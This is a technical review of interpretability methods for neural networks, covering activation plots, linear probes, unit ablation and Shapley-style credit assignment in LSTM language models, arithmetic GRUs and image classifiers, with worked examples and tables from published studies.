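In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) tried plots on a very small network, where they should succeed if size is the only obstacle. Their networks had 15 units and read fully bracketed sums, such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), one symbol at a time. The numbers ranged from −10 to 10, the only operations were addition and subtraction, and a linear readout had to give the expression's value at the end. The training expressions contained one, two, four, five or seven numbers, and the test expressions contained up to nine, or 33 symbols including operators and brackets. Most of the 20 GRUs generalised well to new expressions, with errors that grew slowly with length. Hupkes and colleagues analysed the best one.

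They had two candidate strategies in mind. A recursive strategy works out each pair of brackets separately and puts unfinished results aside on a stack. A cumulative strategy keeps one running total and adds or subtracts each number as it arrives. It needs no stack of results, but it must know its current mode, plus or minus, and must remember earlier modes so that it can restore them when a bracket closes. On the expression above, the two strategies hold different numbers along the way:

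| Number just read | Cumulative: what happens to it | Cumulative: running total | Recursive: value in the current brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | added | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | subtracted | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | added, because one minus lies inside another | 6 | −1 |
| 7 | subtracted | −1 | 6 |
| None (all brackets closed) | | −1 | −1 |

Hupkes and colleagues plotted all 15 units on three expressions, beside the mode that the cumulative strategy would be in at each step. Units 1 and 12 changed sharply whenever the mode switched from plus to minus. The readout weights showed that unit 1 lowers the predicted answer, while unit 12 hardly affects it directly. Unit 10 might have marked the part of the expression to which a minus applies. The last unit seemed to respond to minus signs, but apparently did other things too.

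Hupkes and colleagues called this an interesting puzzle and did not think it settled anything. Two units moved with the mode, but the plots could not establish that the network was computing the mode. The observations were qualitative and covered a small part of the network's behaviour, and nobody could check them by eye over thousands of expressions. They also objected that any plot of single units, however small the network, can reveal a feature only if one unit encodes it. Such a plot will miss an operation that several units carry out together, and it will confuse a reader when one unit encodes several features. Gate-saturation plots of the same network suggested that some units act mostly as memory and that a few change their behaviour with the length of the expression, but Hupkes and colleagues found these plots hard to interpret as well.

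For each strategy, they then computed the number a network following it should store at each step, and fitted a linear probe to predict that number from all 15 units together. Over 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the cumulative strategy's running total and 0.52 with the recursive strategy's values. Another probe predicted the mode with an accuracy of at least 0.98 on expressions of up to five numbers and 0.93 on those with nine.

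The fit was poor on right-branching expressions, such as (1 − (2 − (3 − 4))). All the numbers in these come before the first closing bracket, so a network following the cumulative strategy would never have to restore an earlier mode. It should find them easier than left-branching ones, such as (((1 − 2) − 3) − 4), where it has to restore the mode after every bracket. The probes showed the opposite, fitting left-branching expressions very well and right-branching ones badly. The network's answers were also much worse on right-branching expressions, so its errors may explain part of the misfit. The probe's predictions also drifted at every step, whereas the true running total changes only when a number arrives. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network roughly approximates the cumulative strategy and integrates information more gradually. The evidence supports this modest claim, though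 they tested only one rival strategy, which the 0.95 beat.

### Readable information that the network ignores

Even in ARC's two-number network, a probe can read information that the network does not use. After the first step, the difference between the units is the first input p and their sum is the absolute value of p, so a linear probe can read either without error. The recurrent weights, however, pass on only the difference. If p is −4, the units are (0, 4), and adding 10 to both gives (10, 14), which leads to exactly the same next hidden state. Someone relying on the probe would report that the network represents the absolute value of its input. That information is present, but the report would be misleading about how the network works, because removing the sum changes no output for any input.

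Hupkes and colleagues took high probe accuracy as a sign that the network computes the quantity being probed. They kept the probe linear as a partial safeguard, reasoning that the network's own readout is linear and that a probe should read out the answer, not compute it. They also warned that probing the gates might require a non-linear model, which could infer features that the network does not use. The two-number example shows that even a linear probe can mislead. Changing the hidden state along the probe's direction and checking whether the output changes would test whether the network uses the quantity, but their paper does not include that experiment.

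A failure to read information from a network's internal values is also ambiguous. *Visualizing RNN States with Predictive Semantic Encodings* (2019) questions whether raw activation values reveal much about the flow of information. Its method instead trains a linear model on each kind of internal vector in an LSTM to predict the next word, and displays the predictions. Their error was measured by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. The network itself scored 66.5, and a linear model that read the last layer's output scored 70. A linear model that read the same layer's memory cells did worse by several orders of magnitude, even though the network computes that output from those cells through the output gate. The cells hold information for later use, in a form that does not translate directly into the next word.

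Probes still have a clear advantage over plots. They give a numerical result, cover the whole test set, and can find a quantity whether one unit or all fifteen encode it. Their results can also count against a hypothesis, as they did against the recursive strategy. But the researcher has to name the quantity beforehand, which someone browsing plots does not have to do.

### Claims that nobody tests

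*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) argues that work relying on plots has a more general fault, in that researchers build intuitions from vivid examples without turning them into claims that an experiment could refute. A striking image makes researchers feel that they understand the network, whether or not it represents the network faithfully. They can also see in it the pattern they already believed in, as in a Rorschach test.

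In their account, someone who sees a picture of a single unit may assume that the picture is typical of what the unit does, that the unit is responsible for a distinct part of the network's behaviour, and that the network as a whole works in the same way. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) cites a 2021 finding relevant to the first assumption. Some neurons in BERT, a transformer language model, looked interpretable to researchers who examined the inputs that activated them most in one dataset, but seemed to do something completely different in another. A quote cell that has been observed only on *War and Peace* might likewise behave differently on other text.

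Leavitt and Morcos rank hypotheses by how easily evidence could refute them. "If selectivity for a feature matters, we should find selective neurons" is weak, because such neurons could exist by chance or without any function. A stronger version predicts that ablating neurons selective for a feature will lower accuracy on inputs that contain it, in proportion to their selectivity. It also specifies that the rival view gains support if ablating a direction across many units does more damage than ablating single units. Their case rests partly on experiments in image classifiers, themselves limited, that found little link between a unit's selectivity and its importance.

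By this ranking, the claim that quote cells exist is weak, but Leavitt and Morcos allow that proof of existence is worth more where there was good reason to doubt it. Karpathy and colleagues had a reason for doubt, the 100-character limit on the error signal, although it was an argument about what might go wrong rather than evidence that it did. Their existence claim therefore stands despite the criticism. The further claim that the network closes its quotations because of a quote cell is the sort of untested claim that Leavitt and Morcos criticise.

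### Whether people draw the right conclusions

Leavitt and Morcos also complain that researchers seldom run controlled experiments on the people their pictures are supposed to inform. Most recent experiments of this kind concern image models. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes one in which 1,150 online participants studied examples of an image classifier's decisions and then tried to predict new ones. Some saw a heat map of the regions that mattered to the classifier, and others saw no map. A control group saw a map that showed whatever was visually prominent in the image and contained no information about the classifier. That group predicted the classifier's decisions less well than the people who saw no map.

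Testing whether people understand a single unit is harder. In a common test, participants see images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images belongs with the strong ones. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) points out that people can pass by elimination. If the weak examples and one of the new images all show corn, participants can pick the other image without knowing what the unit responds to. The paper therefore adds a control that replaces the strong examples with nearly uninformative images. Participants who still score above 50 per cent in this control are relying on something other than an understanding of the unit.

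*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses a more demanding task. Its 21 initial participants saw five images that strongly activated a feature, wrote down what they thought it responded to, and then predicted its activation on each patch of ten further images. The two features, tree branches and bodies of water, were both among the most strongly activating ones. The researchers removed participants whose explanations for both features were missing or very vague, such as "I don't know". This makes sense for checking the explanations that people did give, but it also removes those who could not interpret the images, so the results cannot be used to estimate how often viewers fail to explain a typical unit.

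Cost is now a weaker reason not to test how well people can interpret individual units. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that choosing more carefully which images to show, and combining the raters' answers statistically, cut the estimated cost of a large study of vision neurons from $108,000 to $720. A similar study of recurrent units would also have to cover how a unit's values change over time. Participants would see a unit's values over some passages and predict them over others, including passages from a different kind of text.

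### What plots contribute

A cell that stays on through one long quotation after another refutes the claim that training never produces a local code, and the claim that no part of a language model's hidden state can be interpreted. This holds whatever the other 95 per cent of cells are doing. Averaging over units would have hidden the few exceptional cells.

Plots also give researchers hypotheses to test. The search for matching phrases in LSTMVis led to the statistical check on noun and verb phrases. A genomics researcher who used the tool noticed that one layer of a network used very few of its units and that another contained artefacts from a misaligned component, and both observations informed later designs. Leavitt and Morcos accept this use of plots, calling intuition an indispensable first step and noting that researchers can use one method to form a hypothesis and others to test it.

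To test a quote cell, an experimenter can hold it at its usual value outside quotations while the network reads a quotation. If the network relies on that cell alone, the probability it gives to a closing quotation mark should fall to about its level in ordinary text, and its other predictions should change little. If the probability barely moves, a probe on the remaining units can show whether they also contain the information, and ablating the probe's direction can show whether the network uses that information. Lakretz and colleagues combined ablation and plots in a similar way for units that carry grammatical number.

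## Single-unit knockouts in LSTM language models

Ablating units one at a time has led to a detailed explanation of at least one skill of a recurrent language model. Lakretz and colleagues used this method to find two units that let an English LSTM make a verb agree with a distant subject, and then worked out how those units operate. The same ablations did not reveal another group of units that handle agreement over short distances.

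### The agreement test

In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb has to agree with "boy", although "cars" is closer. Given the words before the verb, a language model should assign "greets" a higher probability than "greet". Guessing between the two forms would be right 50 per cent of the time.

Other researchers had trained the model to predict the next word of Wikipedia text, without training it specifically on agreement. It has two layers of 650 units. Lakretz and colleagues generated test sentences from templates, 600 for each combination of singular and plural nouns. In the easy sentences, the verb follows the subject directly or after an adverb or two. In the hard ones, a noun of the opposite number, called an attractor, comes between the subject and the verb. Lakretz and colleagues also used an existing set of natural sentences from a corpus.

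Two of the 1,300 single-unit ablations, those of units 776 and 988, had exceptional effects. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and a dash marks a drop of less than 10 points.

| Words before the verb | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy | 100 | – | – |
| The boys | 100 | – | – |
| The boy near the car | 99.2 | – | – |
| The boys near the cars | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
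| The boys near the car | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boy near the cars | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boys near the car kindly | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| The boy near the cars kindly | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| Natural sentences | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

Zeroing unit 776 lowers accuracy only when the subject is plural, and zeroing unit 988 lowers it only when the subject is singular, so Lakretz and colleagues call them the plural unit and the singular unit. This selectivity is good evidence that the units do something specific, because merely disrupting the network should lower accuracy for both kinds of subject. The key findings also held in networks trained from different random weights or with different settings.

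### From two units to a mechanism

Lakretz and colleagues plotted the gates and memory cells of the two units to find out what the units do. When the network processes a singular subject, the singular unit's forget gate closes, which clears the old contents of the cell, and its input gate opens, which writes a negative value. The input gate then closes and the forget gate opens, so the cell keeps its value while the network processes the attractor. The output gate opens just before the verb. The plural unit does the same for plural subjects.

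Contrary to the simplest version of this scheme, the input gate stays slightly open for one word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns such as "car dealers", where the second noun determines the number.

Each unit's output weights to singular verb forms have the opposite sign from its weights to plural forms, so a negative value in the singular unit makes singular verbs more probable.

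The gates also have to open and close at the right words, which requires some information about sentence structure. To find where this information comes from, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict how many grammatical phrases are still open at each word, using sentences chosen so that this number did not simply increase with word position. The probe accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in this number, and a small group of units had unusually large weights in it. On most of the hard sentences, ablating this group lowered accuracy more than ablating random groups of the same size did.

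One member of the group, unit 1150, has a very regular activity plot. Its activity rises from the subject to the main verb and drops immediately afterwards, even when a relative clause with its own verb separates them. Its weights to the forget gates of the two number units are 8 and 11 standard deviations above the average incoming weight, and its weights to their input gates are 16 and 7 standard deviations below. When unit 1150 is active, these weights tend to make the number units retain their stored values and reduce the influence of new words. After the verb, its activity turns negative and has the reverse effect.

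The evidence that unit 1150 is the controller comes from its plot and its weights. According to a later paper by the same group, no unit other than 776 and 988 had a comparable effect when removed alone. A researcher using only knockouts would therefore have found where the network stores the number but not what controls when it is stored.

### What the knockouts missed

Removing any single unit did little harm on the easy sentences. The number units began to matter as the distance between subject and verb grew, even without an attractor. On sentences such as "the boys openly and deliberately greet the guy", removing the plural unit lowered accuracy from 99.3 to 79.2 per cent. But with only one or two adverbs and no conjunction, removing either number unit had little effect, so the network must have been getting the subject's number from somewhere else.

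Lakretz and colleagues tested whether the rest of the network also stores the subject's number, using a probe that read every unit except the two long-range number units. They trained the probe on activations at the subject, then applied it to later words in sentences with an attractor, a noun between the subject and the verb that differs from the subject in number. The probe stayed accurate for the next few words, but at the attractor it almost always predicted the attractor's number instead. The rest of the network holds the number of the latest noun, whether or not that noun is the subject.

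They identified ten such short-range units in the second layer, partly because the units' output weights separate singular from plural verbs in the same way as those of the long-range units. Removing all ten at once lowered accuracy on every easy test significantly more than removing random groups of ten did, which is an example of the kind of redundancy calculated earlier.

The two mechanisms may also work against each other. When the network chose the wrong verb, the long-range units nearly always encoded the right number. Lakretz and colleagues suspect that the short-range units, which by then encoded the attractor's number, outweighed the long-range units, but left this interaction to future work.

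Testing only on ordinary text can also lead researchers to dismiss a unit that is essential for a rare construction. Removing the singular unit lowered accuracy by 33 points on sentences like "the boy near the cars" but by less than 10 on the natural sentences, where the unit would not have stood out. The natural set mixes many kinds of sentence. If one in ten had a singular subject and a plural attractor, and the removal lowered accuracy by 33 points on those and had no effect on the rest, the overall drop would be 3.3 points.

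### Number and gender in Italian

Two exceptional units in one English-language network could be an accident of training. In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) repeated the search in 20 Italian-language networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They removed each unit alone and ranked the units by how much damage this caused. They then removed the top unit, the top two, and so on up to the top ten.

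When the subject was plural and the attractor singular, removing fewer than four units reduced every network's accuracy to chance. On average, removing two units was enough, which is less than 0.2 per cent of a network. Italian adjectives also agree with the subject in gender, and removing three units brought average accuracy on gender agreement close to chance. These units were separate from those for number, which is consistent with a local code for each feature.

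The encoding of number varied between networks. Unit 815 in one of them takes negative values for one number and positive values for the other, so it fills the role of both English units. Of the 20 networks, 19 had a top unit with the expected gate behaviour, and seven of those used a two-sided code like this one. A researcher who knows that a network has a local code for number therefore can't infer how many units to expect or what their values mean.

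Removing more units took accuracy on plural subjects below chance, so the networks gave the wrong verb the higher probability more often than not. The singular attractor's number, which the short-range units would hold, does not explain this on its own. An attractor also favours the wrong verb when the subject is singular and the attractor plural, yet accuracy in that case stayed consistently higher. Lakretz and colleagues conclude that the networks default to singular verbs and use the long-range units mainly to signal a plural. An accuracy of 50 per cent after ablation may therefore reflect a default answer that is right for some sentences and wrong for others, rather than random output.

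Ranking units by their individual effects avoids testing every possible group, but redundant units rank near the bottom, so the top ten can miss them. The experiment therefore shows that a few units are necessary for long-distance agreement, but it is less suited to finding every unit that carries grammatical number. Lakretz and colleagues found ten short-range units in one of the networks by other means.

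Their explanation predicted that the network would fail on new sentences where it had to carry two grammatical numbers at once, because so few units can carry a number over a long distance. In the Italian equivalent of "the son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids", "son" agrees with "avoids" and "girl" agrees with "loves". The long-range units would already be holding the number of "son" when the network reads "girl". Lakretz and colleagues therefore expected errors on the inner verb but not on the outer one, and they found them. In the hardest cases, the network fell below chance on the inner verb, whereas Italian speakers made more errors there than on the outer verb but stayed above chance. Correctly predicting untested behaviour supports a mechanism more strongly than another knockout on the original sentences would.

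### Three nouns in one unit

A network trained on many deeply nested sentences might learn to hold the grammatical number of several nouns at once. Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Can RNNs Learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?* by training small LSTMs on an artificial language. Its sentences can contain three nouns followed by three verbs that agree with them in reverse order, so the first verb agrees with the last noun. The words between them have no grammatical number.

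In one of these networks, with two or three nouns, unit 23 was the only unit whose removal reduced accuracy to around chance, and it did so for every verb except the innermost when the matching noun was singular. For plural nouns, no single removal had this effect until there were five of them. For the innermost verb, no single removal caused a large drop at any depth, which again suggests that many short-range units store the number of the latest noun.

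The plots show how one unit can serve several verbs. The latest noun has a large effect on unit 23's value, and earlier nouns add smaller effects. Lakretz and colleagues call this code "fractal-like".

A simplified version shows that such a code can make a single number work as a stack, a memory that returns the most recent item first. A singular noun counts as +1 and a plural noun as −1. After each noun, the new stored value is a third of the old one plus the noun's number. For a singular, a plural and another singular noun, the stored value goes from 1 to −0.667 to 0.778. The final value is positive, so the first verb should be singular. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by 3 recovers −0.667, so the second verb should be plural. Adding 1 and multiplying by 3 recovers 1, so the third should be singular.

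This kind of code is fragile because older nouns are stored at smaller scales. In the simplified version, changing the last noun moves the final value by 2, but changing the first moves it by only 0.22. When Lakretz and colleagues placed twelve filler words between successive nouns and verbs, the real unit's values for singular and plural first nouns were no longer clearly separate just before the outer verb. None of the recurrent designs they tried generalised properly to nesting deeper than in training.

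Knockouts established that the middle and outer verbs depend on unit 23, but could not have revealed that the unit holds several grammatical numbers at different scales. Plots showed that its value also reflects the number of the last noun, although the network could do without the unit for the innermost verb. The network's overall activity followed a similar pattern, so unit 23 may be part of a wider code, though it is indispensable for some verbs.

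### The sentiment neuron

The best-known single unit in a recurrent language model tracks whether a review is favourable. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon reviews. The model learned only to predict the next byte of text, usually one character. They ran it on labelled reviews and trained a linear classifier to predict the label from the memory cells' final values.

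A threshold on a single unit classified the sentiment of IMDB film reviews with 92.30 per cent accuracy, while a classifier that used all 4,096 units reached 92.88 per cent. Radford and colleagues took the small difference to suggest that this unit holds almost all the information the model retains about sentiment. When they fixed the unit at +1 during text generation, the network produced mostly favourable reviews, and at −1 it produced mostly unfavourable ones. The unit did not fully control sentiment, since one sample generated at −1 begins "Great little item". Still, the experiment showed that the unit affects what the network writes, which a classifier alone could not have established.

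In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest tested the claim about information by deleting the unit from the classifier's inputs. They used four collections of reviews, including the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of single sentences from film reviews. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Units available to the classifier | SST | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
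|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| The sentiment neuron only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

A classifier using only the sentiment neuron reaches 91.46 per cent on IMDB, but removing that neuron from the full set of units lowers the score by only half a point. The neuron is nearly sufficient for the task but hardly necessary. This can happen if the other units contain the same information, since a classifier can then do well with either source. Radford and colleagues had shown that the other units add little once the sentiment neuron is available, but this does not imply that they contain little information about sentiment.

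Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on SST, each using 100 randomly chosen units, and most of them did better than the sentiment neuron alone. Comparing 100 units against one is uneven, and the sentiment neuron is still unusually informative for a single unit. But random groups could not outperform it if nearly all the sentiment information were in that neuron.

The deletion does not show whether the LSTM itself needs the unit, because Donnelly and Roegiest removed it from the inputs of a new classifier and left the LSTM intact. The sentiment neuron could still influence other units through the recurrent weights at every byte, so some of the information in those units may have come from it. Testing whether the LSTM needs the neuron would require holding it at its average value while the LSTM reads a review, then measuring both the LSTM's predictions and how well sentiment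 can still be predicted from the other units. Neither paper includes that experiment.

Retraining a network after removing a part can hide how much the original network relied on that part. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) found this in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, using non-recurrent networks that label words. Each word entered the network as a vector of 50 numbers. They set one number at a time to zero and measured the relative change in the log-probability of the correct label. With one common type of word vector, the 31st number dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained the network, the 26th became dominant. When they removed both and retrained, the network used many of the remaining numbers and performed as well as before, so the task did not require the 31st number even though the original network relied heavily on it.

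Training can also affect how much a network concentrates information in a few places. Li and colleagues found that importance was more evenly spread in networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it cannot depend on any one of them. In their comparison of recurrent networks, they erased words from the input rather than units. Erasing "greatest" from a review had a much larger effect on an LSTM than on a plain recurrent network. Erasing a word sometimes helped, as with "shame" in a favourable review of a film that evokes shame. These results show which words a recurrent network depends on, but not where in its hidden state it stores them.

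The name "sentiment neuron" can mislead, because Radford and colleagues describe the unit as a running estimate of local sentiment, not of the whole review's sentiment. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test example, the accuracy of the classifier that used every unit's final value fell from 91.76 to 52.17 per cent. A classifier that used each unit's average over the whole text was unaffected. The first classifier had evidently learned to rely on values that reflect the last few words.

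### Units that specialise in labels

Sentiment has only two values here, and units have more room to specialise when a task has more possible answers. In *What Part of the Neural Network Does This?*, Xin, Lin and Yu (2019) studied a 50-unit LSTM that marks names in text by giving each word one of nine labels, such as the first word of a person's name, a later word of an organisation's name, or no name at all.

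Unit i contributes its value h(i) times a readout weight W(i, j) to the score for label j. Xin and colleagues define the unit's sensitivity to the label as

s(i, j) = mean of W(i, j) h(i) when the network predicts j − mean of W(i, j) h(i) otherwise

Some units were sensitive to one label, some to several and some to none. For each of four labels, Xin and colleagues set units to zero cumulatively, starting with those most sensitive to that label. Accuracy on the chosen label fell much faster than accuracy on the others. Where two labels shared an important unit, removing it reduced accuracy on both. These results are useful confirmation because the sensitivities came from different text than the ablations.

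Overall accuracy hardly changed, which Xin and colleagues interpret as robustness. Accuracy may have stayed high partly because most words in ordinary text are not part of names, so a network can lose a whole category of names with little effect on the total. The singular unit was hard to detect on natural sentences for a similar reason.

The sensitivity measure covers only a unit's direct contribution to the current label. A unit that stores information for later words, or controls other units' gates as unit 1150 does, could be important and still score low. The groups that Xin and colleagues removed are therefore the units that contribute directly to a label, and other units may help to compute it.

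### Following paths through time

All the LSTM knockouts described so far keep a unit at zero for the whole sequence. In *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) object that this ignores when the unit acts, and that zero may not be a neutral value. They reanalysed the English network and template sentences from the 2019 agreement study with a method that tracks the subject's grammatical number from word to word.

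They first construct a version of the subject with no number, halfway between the network's input vectors for, say, "boy" and "boys". They then move gradually from this neutral vector to the real one and measure how the score of the correct verb changes relative to that of the wrong verb. By the chain rule of calculus, the total influence is a sum over all the routes from the subject to the verb:

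influence = Σ over paths of Π over steps (∂ next value / ∂ previous value)

Here Π multiplies the derivatives along a path, and the method averages the result over the points between the neutral vector and the real one. Each path specifies which gate or cell the influence passes through at each word, so the method can treat the same unit at two different words as separate parts.

The same path always carried the most positive influence. It runs through the first layer to the second layer's memory cells at the subject, stays in those cells until the verb, and then goes to the output. Its share was 47 per cent when a singular subject came directly before the verb, but only 10 per cent when an attractor came between them and there were 6,946 paths. The two most influential units within this path were those the knockouts had found. The agreement between such different methods is strong evidence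 that these units matter.

The methods give different results about what the units do. Lu and colleagues found that both units were influential for singular and plural subjects alike. They suggest that the results differ because ablation sets the units to zero, and the gate plots support this explanation. The singular unit writes a value when the subject is singular and stays close to zero when it is plural. Setting it to zero therefore barely changes its signal in a plural sentence, though it changes it greatly in a singular one. Zero ablation would make the unit look irrelevant to plurals even if the network uses its near-zero value as evidence that the subject is plural.

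Lu and colleagues also tested the paths by ablation. At a chosen word, they fixed the values that feed the memory cells to their averages, leaving the same units free at other words. They used averages because setting an LSTM's gates to zero would stop the gates from working. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over all combinations of singular and plural nouns.

| What remains free to vary | Second noun before the verb | Second noun and adverb before the verb |
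|---|---|---|
| Everything | 87 | 96 |
| Everything except the subject's main path | 51 | 55 |
| Everything except the second noun's main path | 93 | 99 |
| Only the subject's main path | 70 | 69 |

Blocking the second noun's path improved the network's performance, because attractors use the same route as the subject and favour the wrong verb form. A knockout lasting the whole sentence could not have separated the two effects, since it removes the subject's signal along with the attractor's. Lu and colleagues conclude that the subject's main path accounts for most of the network's handling of number. The path is necessary, but on its own it recovers only about half of the intact network's advantage over guessing, so the rest of the network also contributes substantially.

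They also claim that the same two units are the only ones important for agreement in short sentences, where the knockouts had shown no effect. Their evidence does not establish this, because they ranked units only within the main path, which carries less than half of the positive influence even in the shortest sentences, and a high rank does not mean that the other units contribute nothing. Removing the ten short-range units together did lower accuracy on these sentences. The most likely explanation is that the two long-range units also influence the verb in short sentences, but the short-range units can replace them there.

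## Removing groups of units, and dividing the credit among them

Removing units one at a time did not reveal the ten short-range number units in the English LSTM, but removing all ten together lowered accuracy even on easy sentences. Group ablation can therefore find units that single ablation misses. Choosing the group is difficult because a layer of 650 units contains more than 10^21 groups of ten.

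Most experiments on groups of units have used feedforward networks, in which each unit computes once per input and no hidden state passes from one step to the next. The results apply to recurrent networks only where the reasoning behind them does not depend on either property.

### Removing units until the network fails

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, studied feedforward image classifiers. They removed units one after another in random order, without putting any back, and plotted accuracy against the fraction removed. They repeated this with ten random orders so that the curve would not depend on any one order.

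Such a curve can reveal redundancy. In the earlier case, three units hold copies of one signal. If an experimenter removes a random 30 per cent of the units, the chance of losing all three copies is about 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent. If the experimenter removes 80 per cent, the chance is about 51 per cent. Accuracy on anything that depends on the signal will usually change little at first and fall sharply later.

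Morcos and colleagues saw a similar pattern in networks trained with dropout on randomly labelled digits, which a network can only memorise. Accuracy held up until the fraction of units removed reached the fraction that dropout had switched off during training, then fell much faster than in networks trained on the true labels. They argue that a memorising network can withstand dropout by copying information to several places, but training does not push it to make more copies than it needs. This argument does not depend on the network being feedforward, so a recurrent network trained with dropout on its units could also hold spare copies, though the experiment does not test that.

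In convolutional networks, replacing units with their averages did more damage than replacing them with zero, so Morcos and colleagues used zero throughout. A likely reason is that ReLU units output zero on many inputs, so later layers often receive zero and may rarely receive the average. LSTM units can be negative or positive and may not often be near zero, so this result doesn't justify zero ablation in an LSTM.

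### Whether selective units matter more

Morcos and colleagues also tested whether the units that respond most clearly to one class of image are the ones that matter most. They defined a unit's selectivity as

selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

where a is the unit's average activity on the class that activates it most, and b is its average activity on all the other classes. A unit that averages 9 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.8. They then removed units singly and compared selectivity with damage, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to +1. It was 0.095 in a network trained on digits and −0.428 in one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Selective units were no more important than other units, and in the second network they tended to be less important.

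Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, doubted that removing single units could settle this, because most networks have so many spare units that removing one does almost nothing. They ranked the units of fully connected feedforward classifiers by a measure of selectivity and by mutual information, which here is how much a unit's on/off state reveals about the class, and removed units cumulatively.

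Ranking all the units of a network together gave results that agreed with those of Morcos and colleagues. In digit classifiers trained with dropout, removing the least informative units did far more damage than removing units at random. Ranking each layer separately reversed the relationship. In networks with ReLU units, removing a layer's least informative units generally did less damage than random removal, and removing its most informative units did more.

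These made-up figures show how both results can be true of one network:

| Unit | Layer | Information about the class | Drop in accuracy when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | 0.1 | 10 |
| B | First | 0.2 | 15 |
| C | Second | 0.6 | 1 |
| D | Second | 0.8 | 3 |

Within each layer, the more informative unit matters more, but the two most informative units in the whole network matter least. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. Amjad and colleagues explain that first-layer units detect general features that individually reveal little about the class, but the second layer cannot work without them. Second-layer units are individually informative but often redundant.

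Leavitt and Morcos instead describe the dispute as a conflict between single and cumulative removals that arises from redundancy. But Amjad and colleagues used cumulative removal for both of their rankings, and their answer changed when they stopped mixing layers. Mixing layers does not fully explain the dispute either, because Morcos and colleagues also calculated the correlation layer by layer and found that it was negative in early layers and absent in later ones. Their convolutional networks used batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity during training, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship in networks trained that way. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause of their disagreement.

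The warning about mixing layers also applies to mixing time steps in a recurrent network, because running the network for ten steps is equivalent to running a ten-layer network whose layers share the same weights. A unit may store information at an early step and output it at a late one, as in the two-number network, so a single score per unit mixes these roles much as a single ranking mixes layers.

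### Networks trained without selective units

Ablating one or more units also cannot show whether a network that never had such units would have learned the task less well. It shows only how much the finished network depends on them, because training adjusted all the other weights while they were present.

In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) trained convolutional image classifiers, none of them recurrent, with an extra term in the training objective that penalised average selectivity across the network. In one network they reduced average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2 per cent. In another, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2 per cent. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried. They also checked whether the selectivity had moved from single units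 to directions in activation space, and concluded that the penalty had suppressed it more generally.

These results are good evidence that image classifiers do not need units that respond to one class, but they do not show that an ordinarily trained classifier ignores the selective units it has. Explaining a particular network still requires knowing what it uses, which ablation addresses directly. The results are also weak evidence about the number units in LSTMs, which are selective for a grammatical feature that the network has to carry across several words. A comparable experiment would penalise number-selective units during training and test whether the LSTM could still handle agreement over long distances.

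Retraining a damaged network is another way to distinguish what the network relies on from what the task requires. Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the filters from each of two important layers of a large convolutional classifier. After retraining for one pass through the training data, the network came within one percentage point of its original accuracy, counting an answer as correct if the right class was among its top five. With repeated rounds of removal and retraining, it came within four points even after losing about 80 per cent of a layer's filters. The original network relied on filters that the task did not require, as Li and colleagues had found for numbers in word vectors.

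### Pairs of units

Meyes and colleagues also removed pairs of units from the 20-unit first hidden layer of their small digit classifier, a feedforward network. Removing some pairs did more damage than the sum of the two single removals, and the excess was largest for units 4 and 16. For one pair, the network misclassified more than half of the sixes only when both units were missing. Improvements in accuracy can also exceed the sum. Removing units 5 and 10 together raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.16 points, while removing them separately raised it by 3.14 and 0.45 points.

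Meyes and colleagues take extra damage from removing units together as a sign of redundancy, but accuracy can show the same pattern when the units' contributions simply add, as with the hundred units that share a signal. Measuring the margin by which the correct answer wins would distinguish the two cases. The margin falls with each removal if the contributions add, but stays the same until both units are gone if they are interchangeable copies. This also applies to recurrent networks, because it depends on the score and not the architecture.

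### Shapley values in practice

Multi-perturbation Shapley analysis extends the test from pairs to groups of every size. The experimenter removes units one after another until none remain, repeats this in many random orders, and estimates each unit's Shapley value as the average drop in score when that unit is removed.

Each order requires about as many tests as there are units. For the 1,300-unit English LSTM, sampling 1,000 orders would take about 1.3 million tests, a thousand times as many as removing each unit once. If the drop that a unit causes varies between orders with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average drop over 1,000 orders has a standard error of about 0.3 points. Halving that error takes four times as many orders.

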